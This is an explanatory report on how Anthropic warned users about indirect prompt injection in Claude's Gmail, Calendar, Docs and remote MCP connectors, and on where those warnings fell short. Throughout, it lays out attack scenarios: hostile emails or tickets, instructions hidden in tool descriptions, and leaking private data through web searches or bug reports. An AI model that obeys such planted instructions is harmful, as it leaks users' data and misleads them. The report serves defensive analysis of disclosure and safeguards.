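# What Anthropic told users about untrusted content in Claude's Google Workspace and remote connectors, 2025–2026

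## How connectors bring other people's text into Claude

A connector lets Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, read from and sometimes act in an outside service such as a mailbox or a file store. Anthropic called connectors "integrations" until mid-2025. In April 2025 it released connectors for Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Docs, along with Research, a mode in which Claude runs many searches in sequence over the web and connected sources before it answers. It added connectors for third-party services in May 2025, a public directory of connectors in July 2025, and the ability to send email in August 2026.

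A mailbox is full of text that its owner did not write, such as newsletters, invoices, calendar invitations and shared files from people whom neither the user nor Anthropic has checked. This text is untrusted content, and anyone who can get text into the mailbox can try to steer the assistant that reads it. Anthropic has written about this danger in several places since 2025, using different terms for different readers.

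### From a question about mail to an answer

The user first signs in to Google and grants permissions on Google's consent screen. This process, called OAuth, gives Claude access to the account without giving it the password. According to Anthropic's support article *Use Google Workspace connectors* (copy dated 27 November 2026), Claude can reach only what that Google account can already reach, and on company plans an owner must first turn the connectors on. These permissions let Claude search the user's mailbox regardless of who wrote the messages in it.

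Next the user asks something, such as what a colleague wrote about a deadline. The model infers that it needs the mailbox, but it cannot open it itself. Anthropic's developer page *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request with a tool's name and inputs, and software outside the model runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation. The model then responds to the longer conversation with either another request or an answer.

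The most important step for security is the return of the search results. The context window, which is all the text the model works from when it produces its next words, then holds the user's question followed by the body of every message the search returned.

The answer includes citations that link to the emails behind it, so a user can trace a claim to its source, but only after the model has processed the message. Anthropic's 2025 support article *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations* describes the same sequence for a connector that could not yet create or change anything. In the 2026 version, Claude can then send a reply, forward a message or share a file. By default, it first shows an approval prompt asking for the user's consent.

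The same loop works for services that Anthropic did not connect itself. In November 2024 the company published an open standard for this purpose, which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presented as a replacement for writing separate code for every data source. Under the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, a program known as a server offers tools to an AI application. The Model Context Protocol (2024) specification lays out the exchange:

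1. The application requests a list of tools, and the server returns a name, a plain-language description and a format for the inputs of each one.
2. The model picks a tool, and the application sends the call to the server.
3. The server sends back text, images or other material, which the application passes to the model.

The specification also recommends that a human be able to refuse any call and that applications validate results before the model receives them. Because both are worded as "should", each application decides how to carry them out.

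Early MCP servers ran on the user's own computer. A remote MCP server runs on the internet, usually under a third party's control, and Claude connects to it from Anthropic's cloud. Anthropic's *Connectors overview* distinguishes prebuilt connectors, such as Gmail, from servers in Anthropic's public directory and servers that users add themselves. A server that a user adds by its web address is a custom connector. The server's operator writes the tool descriptions and decides what the server returns to Claude, and can change both later.

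### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that the model reads, and the model then acts against the user's wishes. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt, for example someone trying to get forbidden output from a chatbot. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application fetches web pages or mail for the model, an attacker needs no access to the application. In one of the delivery routes they described, the attacker sends an email and waits for an assistant to process it. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on their own test applications. The harms they described included theft of personal data, false summaries, and worms that spread when an assistant reads a hostile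 email and sends it on.

Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form on a website and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's input separate from the command so that the database never treats it as one. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explained that a model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far, and nothing inside it marks some of that text as commands and the rest as data. He thought it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem, and advised developers to limit the damage an attack can do.

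Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, measured how well models make this separation. They took short questions with recognisable answers, such as the name for a group of crows, and put each one either among the model's instructions or in the text it had to process. Their score is the share of questions that the model answered when they were in the instructions but not when they were in the data. To calculate it, they counted only the questions that the model answered in the instructions. They built a set of 9,160 test items, and none of the models they tested separated instructions from data well. They also showed a simulated email client that was told only to summarise but, on finding a colleague's ordinary request for a confirmation, sent one. The models are old by now, but the example shows that this failure can happen without an attacker.

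Developers have since trained models to weigh text by its label, so that a tool result carries less authority than a user's request. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* (copy of August 2026), Claude is trained to treat instructions inside tool results with scepticism. Such training lowers the odds of a successful attack but is not a security boundary. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes the same judgement about delimiters, role labels and written warnings to the model. One reason is that models identify the source of text by how it sounds, even when its label indicates a different source, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They attacked six OpenAI models, so their attack success rates do not carry over to Claude.

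### A malicious server and hostile text in a trusted service

Hostile text can come from the operator of a connector or from somebody whose messages an honest connector delivers. The precautions are quite different.

A malicious server is a connector whose operator is the attacker. The operator can hide instructions in what the server returns and misdescribe its tools. The Model Context Protocol blog (2026) noted that a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. Users can avoid most of this danger by choosing their providers carefully, which Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP* (copy of 15 November 2026) advises them to do.

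The advice doesn't protect users against a stranger's email. Gmail is a highly reputable provider, and it is meant to deliver messages from strangers. The server isn't malicious and the tool works as described; the attacker is just one of the many people whose text the service stores. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* lists the places where outsiders can add text: the messages, subject lines and attachments they email; the titles, descriptions and locations of their calendar invitations; and the documents they share and comments they leave in a file store. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in these risks because it sells a security service, but anyone who has received an unwanted invitation can confirm that outsiders can add text in these ways.

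Nobody can vet everyone who might write to them, so a warning about malicious servers alone leaves out an easier attack, sending the user an email. It also suggests to a careful reader that they are safe if they stick to Google's services.

### The three conditions for data theft

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025), the software developer Simon Willison wrote that for an injection to lead to data theft, the assistant must have access to private data, read untrusted content and have some way to send information out. An inbox supplies both private data and untrusted content. Besides email, a web request, an image loaded from an outside address or a link that the user clicks can carry data to whoever runs the receiving server.

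GitHub's official MCP server met all three conditions on its own. It could read private code and public issue reports, which an attacker could file, and it could publish changes where the attacker would see them. More often, users switch on several tools that together meet the conditions, without noticing. The Model Context Protocol blog concluded that the risk depends on the whole session, so whether a mail search tool is safe depends on what else is switched on.

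Willison advises users to avoid the combination. He distrusts filters that vendors advertise as catching 95% of attacks, because he considers 95% a failing grade in web security. His advice is sound but awkward for a product sold on its ability to search private mail and the web together. His conditions also cover only data theft, and an injected instruction can falsify a summary or delete a file without sending any data out.

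### One briefing, three levels of access

Suppose a salesperson asks Research for a briefing before she meets a client. Claude searches her mail for the client's name, checks the calendar entry and opens the shared documents. Anthropic says Research searches hundreds of sources and that Claude can call connector tools during the search without further approval, so she does not review each message before Claude reads it. One of the matching emails comes from an attacker, who included the client's name so that the search would find it.

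If Claude can only read her mail, it cannot send anything to the attacker, but it can still produce a bad briefing. The briefing might omit a complaint, include a price that nobody offered, or recommend a link, all in the same confident tone as the rest. The citations will help her if she opens them. The link's address can also contain private details, which reach the attacker's site if she clicks.

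With web access, data can leave without a click, and Research searched the web from its launch. To fetch a page or run a query, Claude sends a request to someone else's server, and that request could include text from the user's other emails. PromptArmor points out that the server can log the request, so private data can leave through a tool that its maker describes as read-only. All three conditions now hold, and whether an attack succeeds depends on how well the model resists it and on any limits Anthropic puts on the pages Claude may open.

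An attacker has a more direct channel if Claude can send mail. Claude could forward the client's contract, or send the hostile text to her colleagues from her own account. The main obstacle is the approval prompt, which by default appears before Claude sends, replies to or forwards mail. In Auto mode, Claude can take these actions without a prompt unless an automated check flags them or the organisation requires approval, and Anthropic admits in the support article that the check can miss risky actions. For Research with custom connectors, Anthropic advises users to disable any tool that can take write actions, which change something outside the chat.

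A prompt also protects the salesperson only if she can see the mistake in it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that even if instructions were perfectly separated from data and the model obeyed only the user, false data could still end up in the details of a tool call. If the attacker's email only gives a wrong address for the client's new purchasing manager, Claude may address the follow-up to it, and the recipient will look right to her.

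### The documents and the questions to put to them

Anthropic has described its connectors in four kinds of document. Announcements introduce a product to customers and the press. Support articles help people set up or fix a product they already have, so ordinary users are most likely to see a warning there. Developer documentation is for programmers who build on Claude or build connectors for it. A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model, and its readers are mostly researchers and risk specialists. Anthropic uses its system cards to report how its models performed against simulated injections.

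The choice of document matters because Anthropic's warnings about prompt injection can vary by audience. *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* warns developers that attackers may put instructions in the body of an inbound email. It advises them to label where such text came from, screen tool results with a smaller model and keep secrets out of reach. The November 2026 support article on the Google connectors does not mention prompt injection. Gmail users could not follow most of the developer advice, but they can switch tools off, refuse an approval and check a citation if they know there is a reason to do so.

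Any statement about what Anthropic told users depends on the date of the copy it relies on. The 27 November 2026 copy of the support article explains how Claude sends mail, but on 1 December the Gmail page in Anthropic's connector documentation still described the connector as read-only.

Four questions make the documents comparable. The answers are evidence of disclosure; a company may well have defences that it does not describe.

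- **Which threat does the document name?** It may be a malicious server, hostile text in a trusted service, both or neither.
- **What does it ask of the user?** Choosing trusted servers is a decision made once. Watching every tool call is a standing chore, and Research takes away much of the chance to do it.
- **What protection does it claim?** A user can see an approval prompt at work, but has to take "built-in protections" on trust.
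- **Does it give numbers?** An attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks in a test that achieve the attacker's goal, lets a reader judge how much risk remains.

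## April 2025: Gmail, Calendar and Docs access with Research

When Anthropic connected Claude to Gmail in April 2025, it had been warning developers about prompt injection for almost six months. The warnings came with computer use, a beta feature that lets Claude look at screenshots of a computer, move the cursor, click and type. The feature was for developers, who called Claude from their own software and supplied the computer it controlled.

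### The computer-use warnings of October 2024

Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* accompanied the release of computer use on 22 October 2024 and named prompt injection as a concern. The risk came from screenshots, because a computer connected to the internet can display text that an attacker wrote.

The documentation for programmers was more specific. In *Computer use (beta)*, Anthropic warned that Claude will sometimes follow commands it finds in content, such as webpages or images, even when they conflict with the user's instructions. Willison (2024), in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, quoted this passage on the day of the release and noted that it appeared in a big red caution box. The passage does not mention email or shared documents, although webmail open in a browser would appear in a screenshot like any other page.

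Anthropic recommended four precautions:

- Run Claude in a virtual machine or container with few privileges.
- Keep sensitive data, such as login details, away from it to prevent information theft.
- Restrict its internet access to a list of approved domains.
- Have a person confirm any decision with real consequences.

The model card for the release included much the same four, according to the extract Willison (2024) published the next day. Oddly, the card also described prompt injection as the work of a malicious user, the older idea of the attack that Greshake and colleagues had broadened in 2023.

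Anthropic also asked developers to tell their users about the risks and get their consent before enabling computer use in a product. This request appears in documentation that treats Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the current model, so it predates the Gmail connector.

Willison reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had carried out the attack just by putting a line of text on a web page asking the computer to download a file and launch it. Anthropic later tested computer use against injections for its February 2025 system card. By September 2025, Anthropic had kept the original warning in its documentation and added that it trained the model to resist injections and had built an extra layer of defence.

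### What Anthropic launched on 15 April

Anthropic's *Claude takes research to new places* (2025) introduced Research and the Google Workspace connectors together. In Research, Claude would decide for itself what to look into next.

Research launched in early beta on the Max, Team and Enterprise plans in the United States, Japan and Brazil. The Google connectors were also in beta, but were available to every paying user. On Team and Enterprise plans, an administrator had to allow Google access for the whole domain before any employee could connect an account, and had to turn on web search separately. Enterprise administrators could also turn on cataloging, which indexes an organisation's Google Docs so that Claude can find a passage without being told which file to open.

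Claude could already read Google Docs before April. The pre-launch version of Anthropic's *Using the Google Docs Integration* explains that the user picked each document from a list or pasted its address. Claude read only the main text, not comments or suggestions. Choosing files by hand gave some protection, since a stranger's document reached Claude only if the user selected it. But an added document stayed in sync with Google Drive, so anyone with editing rights could change what Claude read next. With the April launch, Claude itself began choosing which messages and documents to open.

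Anthropic wrote in the announcement that Claude could "securely search emails", and it promised "enterprise-grade security" that would keep an organisation's data within its control. The second statement applied only to cataloging, so most paying users were left with the word "securely", which Anthropic didn't explain in the post. In an interview with VentureBeat, a spokesperson described strict authentication and access controls that tie each connection to one user or organisation. These controls keep other people out of the account but don't affect what those people can send to its owner.

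The announcement does not mention hostile text. Anthropic probably did not remove an earlier warning, because a copy of its *Claude takes research to new places* from 30 May 2025 matches the present page on all these points, and reporters quoted the same passages in launch week.

### Citations as the reason to trust an answer

Anthropic offered citations instead of a warning. It promised "easy-to-check citations so you can trust Claude's findings" and said that links to emails and documents would let users verify that Claude was working from recent material.

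A citation lets a user check whether the source supports the sentence. This helps catch a common fault of language models, stating something plausible that appears in no source. It can also expose a suspicious sender if the user opens the link and notices that a claim about a supplier's bank details came from an unknown address.

An injected instruction is a different problem, because the hostile text really is in the source. Anthropic suggested that a parent could use Research to have Claude scan her email and calendar while it searches the web for school dates. Suppose an attacker has emailed her to say that the school trip fee now goes to a new account. Claude reports the new account and cites the email. If she checks the citation, she finds that the email says what Claude told her.

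If Claude also follows an instruction in the message to leave out the school's genuine notice, the parent has no citation to click that would reveal the omission. If Claude follows an instruction to put details from another email into a web search, the search runs before the parent sees any answer. Citations show where the sentences in the answer came from, but they don't record the requests Claude sent while preparing it.

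The spokesperson told VentureBeat that Research answers in less than a minute, while rival products took up to 30 minutes. Opening every message and page behind a long briefing could easily take longer than the search did, and a user who chose Research for its speed has little reason to do it.

In the weeks when web search was still limited to the United States, Anthropic had given better advice in a version of its help article on the feature, telling users to cross-reference the cited sources and to rely on authoritative ones for critical decisions. A parent who compared the account number with the school's own website would catch the fraud. But Anthropic presented this as a precaution against ordinary mistakes and did not mention that someone might write a page to mislead Claude.

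### The Gmail and Calendar support article

Anthropic's support article on the Gmail and Calendar connectors gave users more detail, and two copies from 2025 show how it changed. The later copy is from 16 December. The earlier one carries two conflicting dates, 29 May and 14 November, so it cannot establish what users read on launch day. However, some of its sentences had been published by 3 June, when they appeared in results from Anthropic's help-centre search.

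In both copies, Anthropic made the same main statements about privacy and access. Most of them do little against an injection:

| What Anthropic told users | What it guards against | Effect on an injected instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude reaches only the Google account that the user connected | Access to other people's accounts | None: the attacker's message is already in the user's account |
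| Claude opens mail and calendar only when a question requires it | Reading in the background | Small: the user's own question can bring up the hostile message |
| Claude retrieves the minimum it needs | Needless copying of private data | Uncertain: the model judges what it needs, and the hostile text can ask for more |
| Claude mirrors the user's existing permissions | Employees seeing files closed to them | None within the user's own mail and files |
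| Retrieved data stays with the chat, and deleting the chat deletes it | Unwanted storage | None: deletion comes after Claude has read the text |
| Anthropic does not train models on connector data | Private details entering later models | None |
| Claude cannot create or change emails or events | Unwanted messages and invitations | Large: Claude cannot mail the data to an attacker |

Only the last statement describes a limitation that takes a serious option away from an attacker, and Anthropic listed it under "Additional considerations" as a missing feature. Anthropic next listed that Claude cannot see images embedded in emails. Its computer-use warning had named images as one of two things that could carry an attack, so this limitation also closed a route for attacks. Anthropic again gave no security reason for the limitation, and an attacker could still use plain text in the body of an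 email.

Anthropic did not say how it enforced the minimum-retrieval promise. If only the model's own judgement holds Claude to the minimum, an injection attacks the judgement that the promise depends on. A software limit on how many messages Claude can fetch per question would be firmer, but the article describes no such limit.

By December, Anthropic had made two substantive changes. It added that an owner must enable the connectors on Team and Enterprise plans before anyone can sign in, and it rewrote the note on training. The earlier note applied Anthropic's standard data policies to text that users pasted from their mail or that Claude repeated in an answer. Under the December note, Anthropic might use such text from people on consumer plans to improve its models if they had allowed training on their chats.

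Prompt injection does not appear in either copy. Anthropic revised the training note, so it was keeping the article up to date and was willing to qualify a reassuring statement when the facts required it. By then it had been warning users of remote servers about injection since May, and it could easily have added a sentence on the subject for Gmail users.

### The Research and Google Drive articles

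The record of the other support articles from spring 2025 is much thinner. Search results from June and July show a line or two of each. In the 14 July results, Anthropic told users that Research would run across both the web and their internal context, such as Gmail, Calendar and Docs. The earliest dated fragment of Anthropic's *Using the Google Drive Integration*, from 24 May, contains only steps for adding a document. None of these fragments contains a warning, but the rest of the articles may have included one.

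Later copies are complete. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Using Research on Claude* repeats the announcement's sentence about citations and trust and does not mention prompt injection. Most of its troubleshooting advice is for people whose Research is not searching enough. Anthropic advises them to tell Claude to use the tool or to pull context from a particular internal source, and says Research does not work unless web search is on.

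The "Privacy & Security" section of Anthropic's *Using Google Drive Cataloging on the Enterprise Plan*, in a copy from December 2025, covers encryption, storage, and a separate index for each user that follows the permissions on the underlying files. These measures are important to a company worried about one employee reading another's documents, but they do not deal with a document whose text is itself the attack. An index that is good at finding passages "buried in lengthy documents", as Anthropic put it in April, will be just as good at finding passages that an attacker put there.

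Anthropic also ran a webinar for business customers, *Claude for Work*. The programme listed live demonstrations of Claude analysing emails, calendar events and documents alongside web searches, and guidance for administrators on enabling the features. It did not list security as a topic, though the speakers may have raised it.

### What reporters asked

When journalists covering the launch asked about risk, they asked about privacy. VentureBeat got the fullest answers. Besides describing the access controls, the spokesperson said that Anthropic does not train on user data by default and that citations let people see where information came from.

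Engadget noted in *Anthropic's Claude can now read your emails* that the announcement described special security controls for Enterprise customers but did not explain whether other users could keep Claude away from sensitive information in their mail. BGR complained in *Claude's Big Upgrade Supposedly Does Deep Research Faster Than ChatGPT* that the announcement gave too little information on security and privacy. Both outlets focused on what Claude might see and did not ask who else could write to the mailbox or what Claude would do with those messages.

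Other reports focused on the product. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic adds research tool, Google Workspace integration to Claude* (2025) explained that Research could search internal documents and the public web, and said that citations help verify the output. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI assistant Claude gets agent-based research and Google Workspace integration* covered features, plans and competitors. The safety concern in Landi's *Anthropic’s Claude AI can now search your Gmail inbox for you* (2025) was about disinformation from a video generator that Google had announced the same day.

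No one questioned Anthropic about injection in this coverage, even though Willison and Rehberger had discussed and demonstrated the attack on another Claude product the previous October. The people who knew about the attack wrote for programmers, while the press covered the April launch as office software news.

### Whether read-only access made a warning unnecessary

Anthropic did not publicly defend the omission, but it could reasonably have argued that the October warning applied only to Claude's control of a mouse and keyboard, so Research did not need it. Claude could not send, delete or change anything in the user's Google account. Computer use was far more dangerous, since a hijacked Claude could download and run a program, as it did for Rehberger. Anthropic's documentation had also said that computer use carried risks distinct from those of chat interfaces, and Research was part of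 a chat interface.

The argument is right about actions. Someone who sent a hostile email in April 2025 could not make Claude forward the inbox, because Claude could not send mail until August 2026. This limit justified a milder warning than the one for computer use.

It is much weaker on the theft of information. Two of the four precautions from October were to keep sensitive data away from Claude and to restrict Claude to approved domains. Both limited what Claude could read and where it could connect, so they would also make sense for an assistant that couldn't control a mouse. Research went against both by design. It gave Claude access to the user's mailbox, which for many people holds password resets, contracts and medical letters, and it searched the open web during the same task.

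Anthropic's first example for Research makes the problem concrete. A marketing team plans a product launch by having Claude collect competitive intelligence from the web while it pulls product specifications and strategy documents from the company's files. The pages it reads for this belong to competitors, who would very much like to see those specifications. If one of them had placed an instruction on a page, telling Claude to include the product's name and price in its next search or in the address of the next page it opened, the attack would have unfolded like this:

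1. Claude reads the specifications, which stay in its context window.
2. It searches the web and opens the competitor's page, so the instruction is now in the same window.
3. It decides what to look into next, with both texts in front of it.
4. If it follows the instruction, its next request carries the private details to an outside server.

This attack does not require write access to Google. The first two steps can happen in either order, because the model has both texts before it makes the request. The attack might still have failed, but the announcement and support articles describe no limit on the addresses Claude could open. None of the launch coverage reports a successful attack of this kind. The danger was plausible given Anthropic's own account of how Claude behaves, but its size in April 2025 is unknown.

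The defence also doesn't account for false answers, which can do harm even when Claude has no way to send anything out. The parent given the wrong account number loses her money by making the payment herself.

Google is a useful comparison because it runs Gmail and offers its own assistant, Gemini, inside it. Two months after Anthropic's launch, Google (2025) told Workspace customers in its weekly update that attackers use indirect prompt injection to take user data or trigger other rogue actions. On its security blog, Google (2025) said that the attack demanded immediate attention across the industry and described its defences for Gemini in Workspace. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, later wrote that the attack threatens users of applications with several data sources and cannot be solved once and then set aside. Since Google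 mentioned rogue actions, Gemini may have had more to protect than a Claude that could only read. Still, Google listed data theft separately, and it told its customers about the attack.

A warning would also have let Claude's users take precautions, such as asking questions about their mail in an ordinary chat with web search off and disconnecting Gmail before starting Research on the web.

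## May 2025: remote servers and the first prompt-injection warning

About two weeks after connecting Claude to Gmail, Anthropic first warned users of Claude's connectors about prompt injection. The warning concerned a different product, connections to servers that other companies run, and appeared in a support article linked at the end of the launch announcement.

### Ten services, custom servers and longer Research

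Anthropic's *Claude can now connect to your world*, dated 1 May 2025, introduced Integrations, which Anthropic later renamed connectors. Until then, Claude could use MCP servers only through its desktop app, and only if they ran on the user's own computer. Integrations also let it use remote servers, from both the web and desktop apps.

Anthropic initially named ten services. Atlassian (the maker of Jira and Confluence), Asana and Linear track projects and tasks. Intercom handles customer support, while PayPal, Square and Plaid deal with payments and financial data. Cloudflare and Sentry help companies run and debug software, and Zapier links thousands of other apps. Users could also add servers not on the list. Anthropic told developers that they could build a server in as little as 30 minutes, and a malicious developer could build one just as quickly.

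Anthropic expanded Research at the same time, adding an advanced mode in which Claude could search the web, Google Workspace and any application the user had connected. In April, Anthropic's spokesperson had promised answers in under a minute. The advanced mode took between five and 45 minutes and finished most reports in 15. Anthropic released both features in beta on the Max, Team and Enterprise plans and extended them to the Pro plan on 3 June.

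Many of the new services let Claude change things. Anthropic's announcement describes Claude creating several Confluence pages and Jira items at once, and Anthropic's *Pre-built Integrations Using Remote MCP* lists creating PayPal invoices and Linear comments among the uses. Claude still could not send email, but a Gmail user who switched on PayPal in the same chat gave Claude another way to send text to an outsider, since an invoice has a recipient and a description.

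The announcement does not discuss any of this. Its final paragraph refers readers to the Help Center for "security and privacy practices when connecting data sources to Claude". Anthropic again relied on citations to build trust in the results.

### The support article of 2 May

The Help Center link led to Anthropic's *About Custom Integrations Using Remote MCP*. On 2 May, the day after the launch, the article opened with a line about availability, followed by a warning sign and four precautions:

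- Add integrations only from trusted organisations that list them on their own websites.
- Review Claude's requests to use tools carefully, especially tools that may send data to outside applications or act in them.
- Enable only the tools most relevant to the conversation, especially before using Research.
- Report malicious servers to Anthropic's security team by email.

Anthropic added that a server's developer might change a tool without warning. It said it tried to block suspicious tool calls, but still suggested "taking precautions to isolate Claude from sensitive data".

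A longer section further down repeated some of this advice and added detail. Anthropic told users to review the permissions a server requests when they sign in, limit them where possible and refuse any that seem unnecessary. It then mentioned prompt injection for the first time, warning that malicious servers may include "hidden instructions that try to make Claude perform unintended actions". It said Claude has built-in protections that "attempt to block these attacks", and told users to pay attention to what goes into and comes out of each tool and to connect only to trusted servers. After this warning, it advised users to watch for changes in how tools behave.

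The article then explained that the developer of a server decides what its tools do, including whether they can delete data. It advised users to click "Allow always", which stops Claude from asking again, only for a server and tool that they trusted "to run unsupervised". It also advised them to switch off any tools they did not need. The article ended with a section on Research.

This was a serious warning, much more than Gmail users had received. Anthropic named the attack, acknowledged by using the word "attempt" that its protections could fail, and gave users several steps to take. It did not describe the protections or say how often they worked. The Claude 4 system card, published later that month, included prompt-injection test results, but Anthropic did not add any figures to later versions of the support article.

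The advice to isolate Claude from sensitive data was the strongest in the article and the hardest to follow. Anthropic had given developers the same advice for computer use, where they could set up a separate machine with nothing valuable on it. But connectors are useful because they give Claude access to the user's own data, and the announcement had promoted Integrations by promising that Claude would gain "deep context about your work". Anthropic didn't explain how to reconcile the advice with that promise. Careful users could try a new server in a separate chat with Gmail and Google Drive switched off, but they had to work this out themselves.

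The warning was also easy to miss. The article on pre-built integrations, where someone looking for Asana or PayPal would naturally start, has no warning, only a line on where to learn about custom integrations. An Asana customer might reasonably assume that an article about custom servers didn't apply to them.

### How the advice fits a malicious server

Anthropic's sentence on prompt injection was about malicious servers. It made sense to address that danger in May 2025, because users could now paste in the address of any server on the internet.

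Someone could publish a fake server that supposedly connects Claude to a popular note-taking app. A user who followed the instruction to use only servers listed on the app maker's own website would find that this one wasn't there. If the user connected to it anyway, the sign-in screen might reveal the problem by requesting access to payment records, which a note-taking tool doesn't need. A server could also work as described for months and then change, as Anthropic pointed out twice in the article.

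A user who watches a tool's inputs and outputs can still miss a prompt injection, because an attacker can hide an instruction in the tool's description. Claude reads the description before making any call, so the instruction never appears in the inputs or outputs. The user then relies on the approval prompt, which may reveal the consequences, for example when Claude asks to call a tool and the request contains part of an unrelated email.

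### A stranger's ticket inside a trusted service

The advice is much less effective when the server is trustworthy but an attacker wrote some of the text it delivers. Intercom, which Anthropic used as an example in the announcement, is a good case. Intercom's AI agent files bugs in Linear when customers report problems, and Claude then looks for patterns in customers' conversations and helps with debugging.

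A support manager who has connected both services might ask Claude to read the week's complaints and file the most urgent bugs in Linear. An attacker posing as a customer could submit a complaint with an ordinary description of a crash and, below it, tell Claude to file an urgent bug with instructions for engineers to install a fix from a particular website. If Claude obeyed, the engineers would see the request in their own bug tracker, filed from the manager's account.

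Most of the article's advice does not stop this. Both servers come from organisations the manager trusts, and Anthropic had named both in its announcement. The permissions are reasonable, because Claude needs to read complaints and create bug reports to do the job. Neither tool has changed its behaviour, and there is no malicious server to report.

Paying attention to tool inputs and outputs could help. The output from Intercom includes the hostile complaint, so the manager would find the instruction if he read every complaint, but he asked Claude to read them so that he wouldn't have to. The input to Linear is much shorter, so if Claude shows an approval prompt with the text of the new bug, the manager has a fair chance of noticing the strange website.

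He loses that chance if he has clicked "Allow always" for the Linear tool. Anthropic's test for doing so was whether he trusted the server and the tool to run unsupervised, and he has good reason to trust Linear. The test doesn't cover what else Claude will read in the same chat, which matters because the tool is safe to leave unsupervised when Claude works from the manager's own notes but not when it works from strangers' complaints.

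The attacker could have emailed the same text instead. If the manager had connected Gmail and asked about the crash, Claude would have brought the email into a chat where the Linear tool was also available. He would have found no warning about this in the Gmail article, and the advice in the article on custom integrations was to check his servers.

Anthropic's advice about inputs and outputs is broad enough to cover a hostile ticket, and disabling unneeded tools limits the damage regardless of who wrote the text. But users have to know what to look for, and someone who has read only that malicious servers hide instructions will stop looking once satisfied that the server is genuine. Anthropic had already described the wider problem to developers in its computer-use warning, and could have told users about it with one more sentence in the support article.

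### Research "without further approval"

Anthropic stated in the article's section on Research that Claude can call tools from a user's integrations "automatically without further approval". It advised users to disable any tools that can take write actions in outside applications, review Claude's approval request carefully, and bear in mind how many requests Claude may send to each service.

The word "further" suggests that Claude probably asks once for permission to use certain tools, then uses them without asking again until the report is finished. If so, users would have a request to review, and the second piece of advice would not contradict the statement before it. Anthropic also told users to be aware of "which tools you're granting Claude permission to invoke", which fits this reading. It did not explain when the request appears, whether one approval covers every tool on a server,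 or whether the approval lasts into the next session.

If this reading is right, approval in Research is a different thing from approval in an ordinary chat:

| | Ordinary chat | Research |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | One call, unless the user has chosen "Allow always" | The use of a tool for the whole investigation |
| What Claude has read by then | Possibly the hostile text | Little beyond the user's question |
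| What the user can check | The details Claude wants to send | The name and purpose of the tool |
| What follows | One action | Any number of calls over as long as 45 minutes |

Reviewing the Research request does little to protect even a careful user, because Claude hasn't read the attacker's text yet. Claude reads it later, when it opens the tenth ticket or the hundredth web page, and by then it no longer has to ask for approval. The general advice to watch tool inputs and outputs also helps little, because even if the user can look through the calls afterwards, any data in them has already been sent.

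Disabling write tools is therefore the most valuable advice in the article. It doesn't depend on the user's attention, and it works equally well whether a malicious instruction comes from a server's operator or a customer. If the support manager switches off the tool that creates bug reports before he starts Research, Claude cannot file the false one. Claude might still recommend the fake fix in its research report, but the fix would take effect only if a person acted on it.

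The advice for Research mentions only write actions, but a query to a read-only tool can also carry information out, as a web search can. Suppose the user has connected a malicious server whose only tool searches a database of market prices. If a hidden instruction leads Claude to include a paragraph from a confidential email in its search, the server's operator receives that paragraph with the query, even though no write action has taken place. Anthropic seems to have had this danger in mind at the top of the article, where it urged care with tools that "may send data to" outside applications as well as tools that act in them.

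TestingCatalog, a site that follows new AI products, concluded at launch that Claude may execute write actions automatically when Research is on (*Anthropic launches Integrations and Advanced Research for Max users*, 2025). Anthropic did not say this as plainly, but its advice would make little sense otherwise.

Anthropic could have switched write tools off by default during Research and let users turn them back on. A permanent ban would have been too strict, because some people want an investigation to end with a new Confluence page. Instead, the protection reached only users who opened the Help Center, read to the bottom of a long article and went through their tools one by one. Anthropic's separate article on Research would not have helped, since it still didn't cover approvals or write tools in May 2026.

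### What developers read about remote servers

Anthropic usually gave programmers more detail about prompt injection than it gave ordinary users. For remote servers, it gave ordinary users more, at least on the pages most directly about those servers.

Anthropic's *Remote MCP servers*, a page for programmers who connect such servers to their own applications, lists much the same companies as the launch announcement. In a version from November 2025, Anthropic stated that it did not own, operate or endorse the servers. It told users to connect only to servers they trusted and to review each one's security practices and terms first. The page does not mention prompt injection, even though it describes the Intercom server as giving real-time access to customers' conversations and tickets. The wording may have been different in May.

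Anthropic's *Building Remote MCP Servers*, from mid-2025, tells developers how a server can communicate with Claude, how users sign in and how to test the server. It doesn't mention prompt injection either. This was a missed opportunity, because an honest developer knows which parts of a server's results come from outsiders. Intercom, for example, can tell a customer's message from an employee's note and could label each before the text reaches Claude. Such labels would not stop every attack, but Anthropic gave developers similar advice elsewhere.

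According to the guide, Claude also accepted servers that require no sign-in and images as tool results. Servers without sign-in have no permission screen to review, and a user checking tool outputs for suspicious text may not think to inspect an image.

In its 2025 security documentation for Claude Code, its tool for programmers, Anthropic encouraged developers to write their own MCP servers or use ones from providers they trust, so here too the advice was about choosing the right provider. It also admitted that "no system is completely immune to all attacks". By July, Anthropic was telling developers who wanted their servers listed in its new directory to avoid prompt injections, but this was a requirement for the servers, not a warning about customers' text.

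### Changes in the wording, 2025 to 2026

By 20 January 2026 Anthropic had renamed the article and shortened its opening. *Getting Started with Custom Connectors Using Remote MCP* still had a warning sign near the top, but the text beside it was now only two sentences. In them, Anthropic told readers that Claude could access and act in services it had not verified, and referred them to the section further down. The version of 15 November 2026 is similar.

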